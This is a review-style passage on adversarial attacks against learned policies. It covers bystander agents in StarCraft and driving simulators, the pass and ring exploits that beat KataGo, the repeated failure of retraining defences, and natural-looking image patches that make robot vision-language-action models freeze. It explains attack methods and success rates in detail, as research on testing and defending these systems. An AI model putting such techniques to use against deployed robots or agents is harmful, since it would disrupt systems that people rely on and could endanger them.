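Gleave and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign, since adversaries apparently could no longer beat the retrained runner just by confusing it. Their inference is plausible but rests on one policy and one round of retraining. PPO finds only one winning strategy, so the new adversaries may have learned to trip the runner because tripping was easier to discover, even if other confusing postures would still have worked. More rounds of retraining would show whether adversaries go back to confusing the runner.

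### Does the adversary need a complicated body?

For classifiers, some theory links vulnerability to the number of input dimensions. Gleave and colleagues hypothesized that a policy's vulnerability similarly depends on how many of its inputs the adversary controls. In Sumo Humans, the adversary controls 24 inputs, which describe the positions of its joints, and in Sumo Ants it controls 15. The adversaries won much less often in Sumo Ants, as the hypothesis predicts.

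But the two games differ in more than this number. A four-legged robot is harder to topple than a two-legged one, so the ant may recover from mistakes that would make the humanoid fall. The difference in dimensions is also small. In the theorem about concentric spheres, the distance to the nearest error shrinks with the square root of the dimension, so going from 15 to 24 would shorten it by only about a fifth. A better experiment would keep the body the same and hide some of its joints from the victim.

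Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that an attack can succeed through very few dimensions of the victim's observation. Their victim is a robot that carries two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road. Neither may cross the road, so the human can affect the robot only by being observed, and no masking test is needed to rule out physical interference. The robot receives 12 exact numbers, such as the positions of the boxes and the cart. Two of the 12 give the human's position, which is irrelevant to the robot's task.

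Lim and Soh trained five robots for 800,000 steps alongside a simulated human that moved at random. They then trained three adversarial humans against each robot, also for 800,000 steps each, and compared the results over 30 runs. The robots scored close to the maximum of 6 with the random human, but a robot's average score fell by as much as 126% against the most damaging of its three adversaries. A loss above 100% is possible because the robot loses 0.005 points for every step it takes. A robot that picked up one box and then stood still until the 500-step limit would score 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

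The robot usually failed by freezing on its way to a box while the human loitered near an edge or corner of its own area. Some adversaries also worked against robots they had not been trained against, occasionally better than the adversaries trained for those robots. An attacker might therefore be able to train an adversary on a substitute robot.

Lim and Soh found that training did not set the weights on the human's position to zero, even though a perfect policy would ignore the human and this is the easiest way to do so. The random human mostly jittered around the same places, so the robot's response to a human in the corner had hardly ever affected its reward. Similarly, the idle weights in the geometric example keep their starting values because their inputs are always zero. Here the inputs do vary in training, but not over their whole range.

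Lim and Soh tested a remedy suggested by this explanation. They trained new robots alongside a human that picks a direction, walks that way for 5 to 15 steps and then picks another, so it covers far more of its area. The adversarial effect disappeared, and all five robots averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 against all 15 adversaries. The weights on the human's position were still not zero, so these robots had apparently learned harmless reactions to the human instead of ignoring it. It is unclear from the paper whether Lim and Soh trained fresh adversaries against the new robots. This matters because a retrained attacker defeated the fine-tuned runner.

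Broader training takes little compute when an adversary controls only two numbers. If each is divided into 20 intervals, there are 400 combinations, and a wandering human can visit all of them. Dividing the 24 joint positions in Sumo Humans the same way would give about 10³¹ combinations. No training run could include more than a tiny fraction of these, although many would be physically impossible and a network generalises from one posture to similar ones.

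### Bystanders in StarCraft and on the road

Gleave's adversaries are the victim's opponents, so the victim has good reason to watch them. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that officially have no part in the victim's task. These are neutral units that belong to neither side of a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, and other cars on a motorway or at a junction in a driving simulator.

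A neutral attacker cannot simply use the victim's losses as its reward, because it may not know how the victim is rewarded, and during the game it observes only its own surroundings. Peng and colleagues assume that it learns the outcome afterwards. They train a recurrent network M to assign a reward to each step from the attacker's partial observations, by minimising

( R_total − [ M(obs₁) + M(obs₂) + … + M(obs_l) ] )²

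where l is the number of steps and R_total is large if the victim failed and zero if it succeeded. The network thereby learns to spread one verdict over the whole episode, and the attacker gets some guidance at every step. On one StarCraft map with two attackers, training took 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million when the reward followed the design of earlier adversarial-policy attacks.

| Victim's task | Win rate without attack | Win rate under attack |
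|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victims and three attackers | 100% | 12% |
| Junction, one victim and three attackers | 72% | 28% |

Peng and colleagues summarise this as a drop from at least 95% to at most 10% in every environment, which is true of the StarCraft maps but not of either driving task.

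The drops are large, but the study has no masking test, so it cannot show how the bystanders win. A neutral unit may distract the victim, or it may just stand in its path. Obstruction is a particular concern in the driving results, where three hostile cars share a junction with one victim. Gleave and colleagues had avoided driving because road users depend on each other's cooperation, so even the best possible driver can be blocked or hit by somebody determined to do it. Peng and colleagues could test for this by hiding the attacking cars from the victim's observations. If the victim then drove well, that would be good evidence of deception, but if it crashed more often, the cars were probably acting as obstacles.

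The tests of defences do not depend on this distinction. Retraining StarCraft victims against a fixed set of attackers raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without attackers from 95% to 35%. The runner that practised only against its adversary also became worse at its normal game. With CAMP, a defence designed for manipulated observations, the victim won only 6% of one-against-one battles under attack. CAMP did better at the junction, where the victim won 44% of the time.

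PATROL, a form of adversarial training designed for two-player games, was the most successful defense. With one victim and one known attacker, it kept the victim's win rate at 82%. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the win rate fell to 38%.

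## Attacks on Go programs and three attempts at defence

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the strongest publicly available Go program and won nearly every game. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, so lack of skill does not explain these defeats. It could explain why the simulated runners, kickers and wrestlers lost to adversarial policies, because they played worse than people would.

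In Go, two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Stones never move. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

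These rules make it fairly clear what counts as natural. Every point is empty, black or white, so the adversary cannot make a faint change as it could to a pixel. It can only place a stone or pass, as any player can, and the victim receives the exact position. It is also easier than in the robot games to tell whether the adversary misled its victim or simply outplayed it, because a Go player can study the game record and point out the move that would have won.

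### KataGo and its search

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu. Its neural network takes in a position and the latest moves, and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo learns by playing against itself. It chooses each move with a look-ahead search, then trains the network to predict the search's choices and each game's winner. By 2022, this had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics processor common in AI research.

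KataGo's search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit, so at 4,096 visits KataGo examines about that many continuations before each move. Without search, it plays the move its network rates highest and is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

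Programs of this type usually decide which move to explore next by picking the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's estimated chance of winning so far, P the probability the network gave it at the outset, N the number of visits to the position, n the number spent on this move and c a constant. A move with a tiny P can go unexplored for a long time. Suppose the network gives the right move a probability of 0.001 and nearly all the rest to a wrong move. The wrong move looks 90% likely to win, and the search provisionally rates the right one at 80%. With c = 1, the search first tries the right move after about 12,000 visits. Even then it relies on the same network to judge the resulting position, so it may dismiss the move again.

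### Adding stones to a finished position

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapted pixel attacks to Go. The attack takes a position from a recorded game and adds one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controls. The perturbation budget is the number of stones that may be added.

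To check that the stones were meaningless, they used a stronger "examiner", a program that searched 800 continuations. A changed position s′ qualified if the same player was to move and

| V(s) − V(s′) | ≤ η

where V is the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning and η a small threshold. When Lan and colleagues added one stone of each colour, each had to be worth no more than a pass. The examiner might make the same mistake as its target, so they forced it to consider the move that had been best before the change. An attack succeeded if the target chose a good move in the original position and a clearly losing one in the altered position.

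With 50 visits of search, KataGo played a losing move after two stones were added in 58% of the games tested from one collection of self-play records. Without search, the attack's success rate was above 90% for the programs tested. In one example, KataGo rescued four of its own stones instead of capturing a large enemy group. Amateur players confirmed that the chosen move was obviously inferior in 90% of the examples they checked.

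The altered boards are legal positions, but Wang and colleagues object that KataGo would never have reached them. The sequence of moves that its network receives implies that it has just wasted a turn on a pointless stone. The earlier definition of a valid state allows any policy to have produced it. Against a particular victim, an opponent can reach only the smaller set

{ s : some adversary π_adv has d(s; π_adv, π_v) > 0 }

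where d(s; π_adv, π_v) is the probability that a game between the adversary and the fixed victim π_v passes through s. A real opponent has to find losing positions inside this set. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who could dictate one of KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

That settles the matter for match play, but many people use KataGo to analyse positions and can load any board they like. For them, an evaluation that changes when somebody adds two irrelevant stones is a real fault.

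### Training an opponent against KataGo

Wang and colleagues' adversary could affect the board only through its own moves. As in the attacks on simulated robots, the victim's policy stays fixed and the adversary learns by playing against it. The adversary may run KataGo's network on any position but cannot inspect its weights. Anyone who downloads the program has at least this much access.

The adversary is a small KataGo-style program with a network and a search. An ordinary Go program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, which would be inaccurate against a victim that plays differently. The adversary uses the victim's network instead. The version used for most of the experiments takes replies directly from this network, without search, even if the real victim will search. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree.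 Against a victim with 4,096 visits, each simulated reply then takes about 4,096 times as much computation.

The adversary's network started from random weights, partly so that it would look for weaknesses rather than simply become a better Go player. Such a beginner loses every game against KataGo and learns little from the results, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. The network also had to predict details such as who would end up owning each point, so it could learn something even from games it lost.

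### Winning by a pass

The first strategy it found exploits the scoring at the end of the game. The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few stones in the large area that KataGo controls. Human players would agree to treat these stones as captured and remove them before counting. KataGo passes because it appears to be winning easily, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, however, uncaptured stones still count. KataGo gets no points for the area containing them, and the adversary wins with the points from its corner.

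This attack beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU days, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo searched with eight visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search and 15% if it did not.

Lan and colleagues replied that the adversary still loses by any realistic judgement, since people do not normally score a game that way. They have a point about human Go, but KataGo had trained and was playing under the Tromp-Taylor rules, and under those rules it lost from a winning position.

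To defend KataGo, Wang and colleagues prohibited it from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program.

### The ring

The new adversary builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's stones join into a ring. It then slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo can save the ring at almost any time by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the ring's last liberty and removes dozens of stones at once. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

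This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. When the repaired KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with the same number of visits, so the repair did not cause the weakness. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%. The adversary used only 600 visits per move throughout, and using more did not improve its results.

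More search protects KataGo to some extent, but fixing this flaw that way takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of game records, includes positions in which KataGo missed the right move even after a billion visits.

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU days. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but the share is 10% under a later, higher estimate of KataGo's total.

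Nobody has fully explained why the ring is so hard for these networks. According to *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, Wu suspects that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree and fails when it closes into a loop. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* proposes that the error concerns eyes. If the network passes a partial count of eyes from stone to stone, it may count the same eye several times around a loop and judge the group safe, because groups with two or more eyes were almost always safe in training. The two explanations are compatible. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a board with a ring and on the same board with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer and differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th, which helps to locate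 the failure but does not identify the faulty rule.

### Other programs, and a human attacker

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was predicting its opponents' replies with a network other than theirs. The strategy transferred much better when a person played it.

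Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the rings without computer help. On a public Go server, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

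A human can carry out the attack without access to the victim's network or millions of practice games against it. Discovering the strategy took the most work, and it only has to be done once. A weakness found in an open program can then be used against a closed one.

Timbers and colleagues independently attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games against AlphaZero when it played without search and 65% when it played at 800 visits. This is further evidence that the problem extends beyond KataGo.

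### Why it matters that beginners beat the adversary

The adversary beats KataGo without being a better Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, convincingly beat the adversary, as *Human games* records, and other novices did the same when the team put it on a public server. Yet KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat a novice. As in the robot games, the players can't be ranked on a single scale of strength, so the adversary must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

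*Human games* acknowledges that the test was imperfect because the adversary used KataGo's network to predict its human opponent's replies. This probably matters little, since a generally strong player can beat a beginner without an accurate model of them. KataGo also predicts human opponents' moves with its own network, and it still beats them.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a program as human-robust if there is no point in its games at which a person of ordinary skill could take over, without hindsight, and consistently get a substantially better result. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over in time would capture the group inside the ring. Like hiding the opponent in the robot games, this test identifies losses in which the victim had a good move available and did not choose it.

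### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring in progress. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found new kinds of ring. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network at 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days against networks that had been trained on these positions. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, and it still used rings. Tseng and colleagues repeated the experiment against the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on such positions for far longer.

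They also started one adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned about rings, hoping it would find a different attack, and it did. This "gift" adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly gives up two of its own, as if it could then capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, blocks the recapture. One of the adversary's lost groups comes back to life, and KataGo's position collapses.

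A comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, suggests why KataGo's network might ignore the input that marks moves forbidden by superko. The rule almost never affects which move is best, and similar shapes turn up fairly often in real games where the gift is harmless. This victim therefore fails on a familiar pattern in which one rarely relevant detail has changed, much as the box-carrying robot failed when a bystander walked into an unusual corner. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so a little more search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring. The exploit is also harder for people to copy. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game in which Pelrine managed it, but against a victim limited to a single visit.

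### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If one batch of examples fixes only one version of an attack, a defender can keep going until the attacker runs out of versions. Tseng and colleagues tried this with iterated adversarial training. They started from the 2022 KataGo network and its original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the victim until its results stop improving, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
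2. Train the adversary against the new victim until it wins most games at a set search level or uses up its compute.

In each round, the victim, playing with 256 visits, quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its current adversary. It also stayed resistant to the adversaries from earlier rounds. Its win rate seldom reached 100%, though, which is odd against an opponent that novices can beat.

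The last adversary in the series still beat the last victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries outside the nine rounds. One started from the early checkpoint without rings but still came to use them. It leaves many stones in atari, one move from capture. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and also failed at high search levels. The nine rounds of training did make a difference, because the original KataGo had quickly begun losing at high search levels once its adversary learned to win at low ones.

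The defence also weakened the victim's ordinary play. The undefended network it started from won 66% of games against the defended version at 4,096 visits. In principle, a Go program can become robust without losing strength, since the only aim is to win and the best possible player is also the hardest to exploit.

### Replacing the network's design

KataGo and the other beaten programs all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches and pass information outward layer by layer. These networks may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe and be unable to extend it to a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate any two parts of the board directly.

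The program played at roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. But the original cyclic adversary, without retraining, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version of the adversary retrained against the program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11, so distance is very unlikely to be the cause.

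This is good evidence that convolution alone does not cause the flaw, but weaker evidence about transformers in general. The program had trained for only 563 GPU days, compared with tens of thousands for KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better.

The table shows the retrained adversaries' results. A dash means that neither Tseng and colleagues' main summary nor the text above gives a result at that search level. The last column shows the compute used to train the adversary, including the earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

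| Defence | Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Ring | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
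| Nine rounds | Last of the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, "atari" ring | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, second ring | 91% | – | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The shares need careful reading because most of the victim's compute taught it to play Go, and very little went into defence. Within the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. Defending against an existing attack therefore takes much less compute than finding the next one. However, the attacker can reuse old work. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU days in total, but 3,378 of those had gone into the adversary it was built from. The new training took only 293 days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim. The 467% for the vision transformer likewise falls to about 73% if only the retraining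 is counted.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have kept adding positions that it misjudges to its training. In Go Magic's 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. The outcome of a fight between groups can depend on the number and kind of liberties, the size of the eyes, and how many groups are involved, and a large enough ring with the wrong combination can still defeat the network. *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions, also warns that Go networks in general are weaker in positions with very large groups and races to capture.

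*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a newer design, which combines convolution with a transformer, cut the success rate of the cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games by the original adversary. The defence based on hand-made positions had done even better by that measure before the adversary was retrained, so this result is weak evidence of how the new design would perform against a new adversary.

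KataGo's training site announced its first official support for transformers in July 2026, with networks stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and began moving self-play to them in late August. A transformer is now KataGo's strongest rated network. Unlike the network Tseng and colleagues attacked, these networks can learn from years of KataGo games that include rings. The site's announcements do not report any test against a freshly trained adversary. Without such a test, the new networks' greater strength is no reason to assume they are safe, because the 2022 network was also the strongest of its time.

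### Learning an attack without learning the idea behind it

A person would see every ring in these experiments as the same trick. The rings vary in size, position and the shape of the small group inside, but the defender's answer is always to capture that group in time. Wu notes that people usually grasp this after a few examples, whereas a network needs enough examples to cover the variations. The defended networks learned to beat particular rings but remained vulnerable to others that would be no harder for a human defender. Adversarial training on pixel noise had failed to protect classifiers against on-manifold changes, which are a different kind of attack, but the Go defences did not reliably protect even against other attacks of the same kind.

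Self-play is the main suspected cause of the original flaw. A program that practises against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side recognises a ring as a target, neither attacks one, and the misjudgement never loses a game. Tseng and colleagues reach this explanation mostly by elimination, after finding that a change of network design did not help. They suggest methods that train a varied population of players, or that aim directly at a strategy no opponent can exploit, as programs for poker and the board game Stratego do. They tested none of these in Go, so the fault may still lie in neural networks more generally.

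Go favours the attacker in that the simulator is perfect, the attacker can practise freely, and one captured ring usually decides the game. The defender benefits from exact rules, at most 362 choices per turn, and as much training data as the victim's owners can afford to generate. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder in less orderly settings, which seems reasonable for the defender, though a real attacker would also find practice harder there. They also propose letting the victim keep learning while an adversary practises against it. In all of these experiments, the victim did not learn while the adversary trained against it, which could take millions of steps.

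## Tests on robots and on agents that operate computers

A Go program receives the exact position of every stone, but a robot with a camera, or a software agent that works from screenshots, has to interpret an image. An attacker can exploit this without touching the sensor feed by placing something where the policy will see it, such as a printed picture on a workbench or a pop-up on a web page. Which defences can help depends largely on whether the policy misreads what it sees or reads it correctly and is deceived.

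### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes a camera image and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs robot movements. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the usual design as

A = f( E_v(v), E_t(t) )

The image encoder E_v turns the image v into a list of vectors, one for each small region. The language encoder E_t does the same for the words of the instruction t. A large vision-language network f combines the two lists and produces the action A. For an arm, A is typically seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

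Most simulated tests use LIBERO, a benchmark whose four groups of ten tasks are called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The tasks in Long take the most steps. Researchers usually report an "attack success rate", which is the share of trials in which the robot fails its task under attack. This rate includes trials that the robot would have failed without the attack.

### What the attacker has to place in view

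The simplest attack adds a patch, a small square whose pixels the attacker can set to any value. These patches usually look like coloured noise. Xu and colleagues use a 50 × 50 pixel patch in a 224 × 224 image, which covers 5% of the picture. Their attack needs the weights of the two encoders but not those of the large network, and it pushes the region vectors as far as possible from their normal values. The finished patches contain shapes that resemble a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder relies too heavily on the arm's appearance, since every training image contains one.

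A natural-looking patch also covers a small part of the view, but the attacker uses only pictures that could pass for ordinary ones, so the patch is harder for people nearby to notice.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, optimised the surface texture of a ball with a radius of 3 cm. They placed the ball at random in the workspace of a simulated two-armed robot performing 13 tasks. On a tidy desk, it lowered the average success rate by 32 percentage points for the policy RDT and by 40 for the policy Pi0. With the ball on a cluttered desk under varied lighting, both policies succeeded about 2% of the time.

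Yang and colleagues did not compare this ball with a plain one. The comparison matters because clutter and lighting alone had already lowered RDT's success rate from 57% to 34% and Pi0's from 75% to 35%, and because even a plain ball can get in an arm's way.

These attackers all need some access to the policy, or to a similar one, while designing the patch or ball, but none needs access to the camera feed. Yang and colleagues used only the policies' outputs, and their optimisation took about a week on one graphics processor.

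### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, make the most direct comparison between noisy and natural-looking patches. They start with a harmless picture, partly obscure it with noise and use a diffusion model to restore it. At each restoration step, they adjust the picture to make the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still, while keeping the picture close to the original. The diffusion model generates only the patch, whereas the forged camera feeds described earlier replace the whole image.

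With access to the policy's gradients, the attack can directly compute how to change the patch. With access only to the policy's outputs, it tries 2,048 random variations of the patch for each of 100 updates and checks which ones bring the robot's actions closer to the target. This takes 204,800 queries per patch, so a real attacker would probably want a private copy of the policy.

The table gives the percentage of LIBERO tasks that OpenVLA, a widely used open model, failed.

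| Added to the view | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Innocent picture | 27.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 39.5 |
| Noisy patch, using gradients | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Natural-looking patch, using gradients | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noisy patch, using outputs only | 43.0 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 42.3 |
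| Natural-looking patch, using outputs only | 100 | 96.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 |

When the attack used gradients, the noisy patch already did almost as much damage as a patch can, so the diffusion model improved the patch's appearance rather than its strength. It also cut the computing time from hours to minutes.

When the attacker could see only the policy's outputs, the noisy patch did barely more harm than the innocent picture, and in Object and Long it did less. The natural-looking patch was much stronger, probably because the diffusion model limits the search to picture-like patches instead of all combinations of pixels. Its 86% failure rate overstates the effect of the optimisation, because the robot completed only 60.5% of tasks even with the innocent picture in view. With the optimised picture it completed 14%, so the optimisation spoiled about three quarters of the tasks that the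 robot would otherwise have completed, but only about two fifths in Long.

A second policy, π0-FAST, failed 14.5% of tasks with nothing added, 20.8% with the innocent picture and 100% with the natural-looking patch, whether or not the attacker had access to gradients. Han and colleagues also made patches using a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots. They label these results "physical", but they ran the tests in the LIBERO simulator. Failure rates with these patches were 100% when the attacker had access to gradients and 79.3% otherwise.

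The patches also partly controlled what the robot did. OpenVLA performed the target action on 82% of steps when the attacker had gradients and on 67% when the attacker had only outputs, compared with 25% without a patch. Han and colleagues conclude that the optimised content caused the freezing, not the mere presence of a patch. The failure rates support this, but the target-action rates can't distinguish the two explanations because the 25% baseline comes from trials without any patch.

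Larger patches cause more failures, up to a point. In Spatial, an attack using gradients made 77% of trials fail with a patch covering 2% of the image, and 99% with one covering 5%.

### Are these patches on the data manifold?

Han and colleagues assessed the appearance of their patches with six automatic measures, including statistics of natural photographs, similarity to the scene without a patch, and the visibility of the patch's edges. Their patches resembled the unaltered scene more closely than the noisy patches did. They did not ask people to look for the patches, and someone who works at the bench every day might notice them.

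None of the six measures can establish that a patch lies on the data manifold. The diffusion model learned from ordinary images, which is a reason to expect its output to be close to their manifold, but the attack adjusts the image at every step to affect the robot, and these adjustments may leave a faint pattern that no ordinary image contains. One test is to pass the finished patch through the diffusion model again without the adjustments, which would approximately project it onto the manifold. If the robot then worked normally, the attack probably depended on such a pattern. Another test is to search a large collection of real photographs for any that make the robot freeze.

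A patch could be an ordinary photograph, and so lie on the manifold of natural images, but still produce a view of the workbench unlike anything in the robot's training data. The benign picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 percentage points, apparently because it was unfamiliar to the policy, though it may instead have covered something the robot needed to see.

### Filters that remove fine detail

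The patch still worked after Han and colleagues applied JPEG compression, added noise, or reduced the number of brightness levels, all of which should weaken a patch that depends on fine detail. Under the heaviest compression, OpenVLA failed 90% of tasks and π0-FAST failed all of them. With added noise or fewer brightness levels, the failure rates were between 98% and 100%.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with milder filters in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their patch made OpenVLA fail 81.0% of LIBERO tasks without a filter, 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with blur.

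These filters clearly do not work as defences, but the failure rates under heavy filtering are hard to interpret. Han and colleagues compare them with 23% and 14%, which match the two policies' failure rates with neither a patch nor a filter. Heavy compression may itself make a robot fail, so the proper comparison is with compressed images that contain no patch. Coarse patterns survive compression and can be just as unnatural as fine grain, so the filters' failure does not prove that the patches are on the manifold.

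### Clutter and position

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, studied where to put a patch as well as what to print on it. They optimised a 25 cm square on one policy, FastWAM, and tested it on five. Three, including FastWAM, are world action models, which also use predictions of how the scene will change. The simulator placed the square beneath an object the robot had to handle and drew it correctly from both robot cameras, with nearer objects hiding parts of it. Xu and colleagues had pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, and no single object in the room would produce that pair of views.

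The table compares failure rates on LIBERO, in percent. Han and colleagues used a harmless picture as the control, and the others used a random patch. The results for Liu and colleagues are for the first of two versions of their patch.

| Study and policy | Nothing added | Control patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, OpenVLA | 23.5 | 39.5 | 86.0 to 100 |
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 |
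| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, FastWAM | 4.5 | 37.8 | 64.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, π0 | 7.0 | 23.8 | 75.8 |

In every row, the optimised patch did far more harm than the control. But the control's share of the harm ranges from about 15% for π0 in the study by Xu and colleagues to more than half for FastWAM. Without such a control, researchers cannot tell how much of the patch's effect comes from clutter.

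OpenVLA, which uses one camera, did worse than the two policies that also have a wrist camera. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view helps, though the policies differ in other ways.

The patch's position also mattered. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to one of three fixed spots on the table, FastWAM failed 15% to 24% of tasks, compared with 37.8% with a random patch beneath the object.

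Some of the tasks in Long involve two objects, and Liu and colleagues moved the same patch from beneath the first to beneath the second. Across the five policies, the robots completed 10 of 300 trials. In 87% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore choose which part of a task to disrupt without computing a new patch. The experiment did not include a random patch for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the patch's pattern.

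### Retraining the image encoder

Xu and colleagues propose a defence that changes only the image encoder. They train a new encoder E, which starts as a copy of the original E₀, to minimise

½ ‖ E(v) − E₀(v) ‖² + ½ ‖ E(v with patch) − E₀(v) ‖²

The first term keeps the encoder's output the same on clean images. The second makes its output on a patched image match the original encoder's output on the same image without the patch. The attack keeps improving its patch during training and regularly restarts from random noise, so the encoder trains on many different patches. The rest of the policy needs no retraining.

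The table gives OpenVLA's average failure percentage on LIBERO. UPA and UADA are two earlier attacks designed for OpenVLA.

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| The patch by Xu and colleagues | 100 | 65.8 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |

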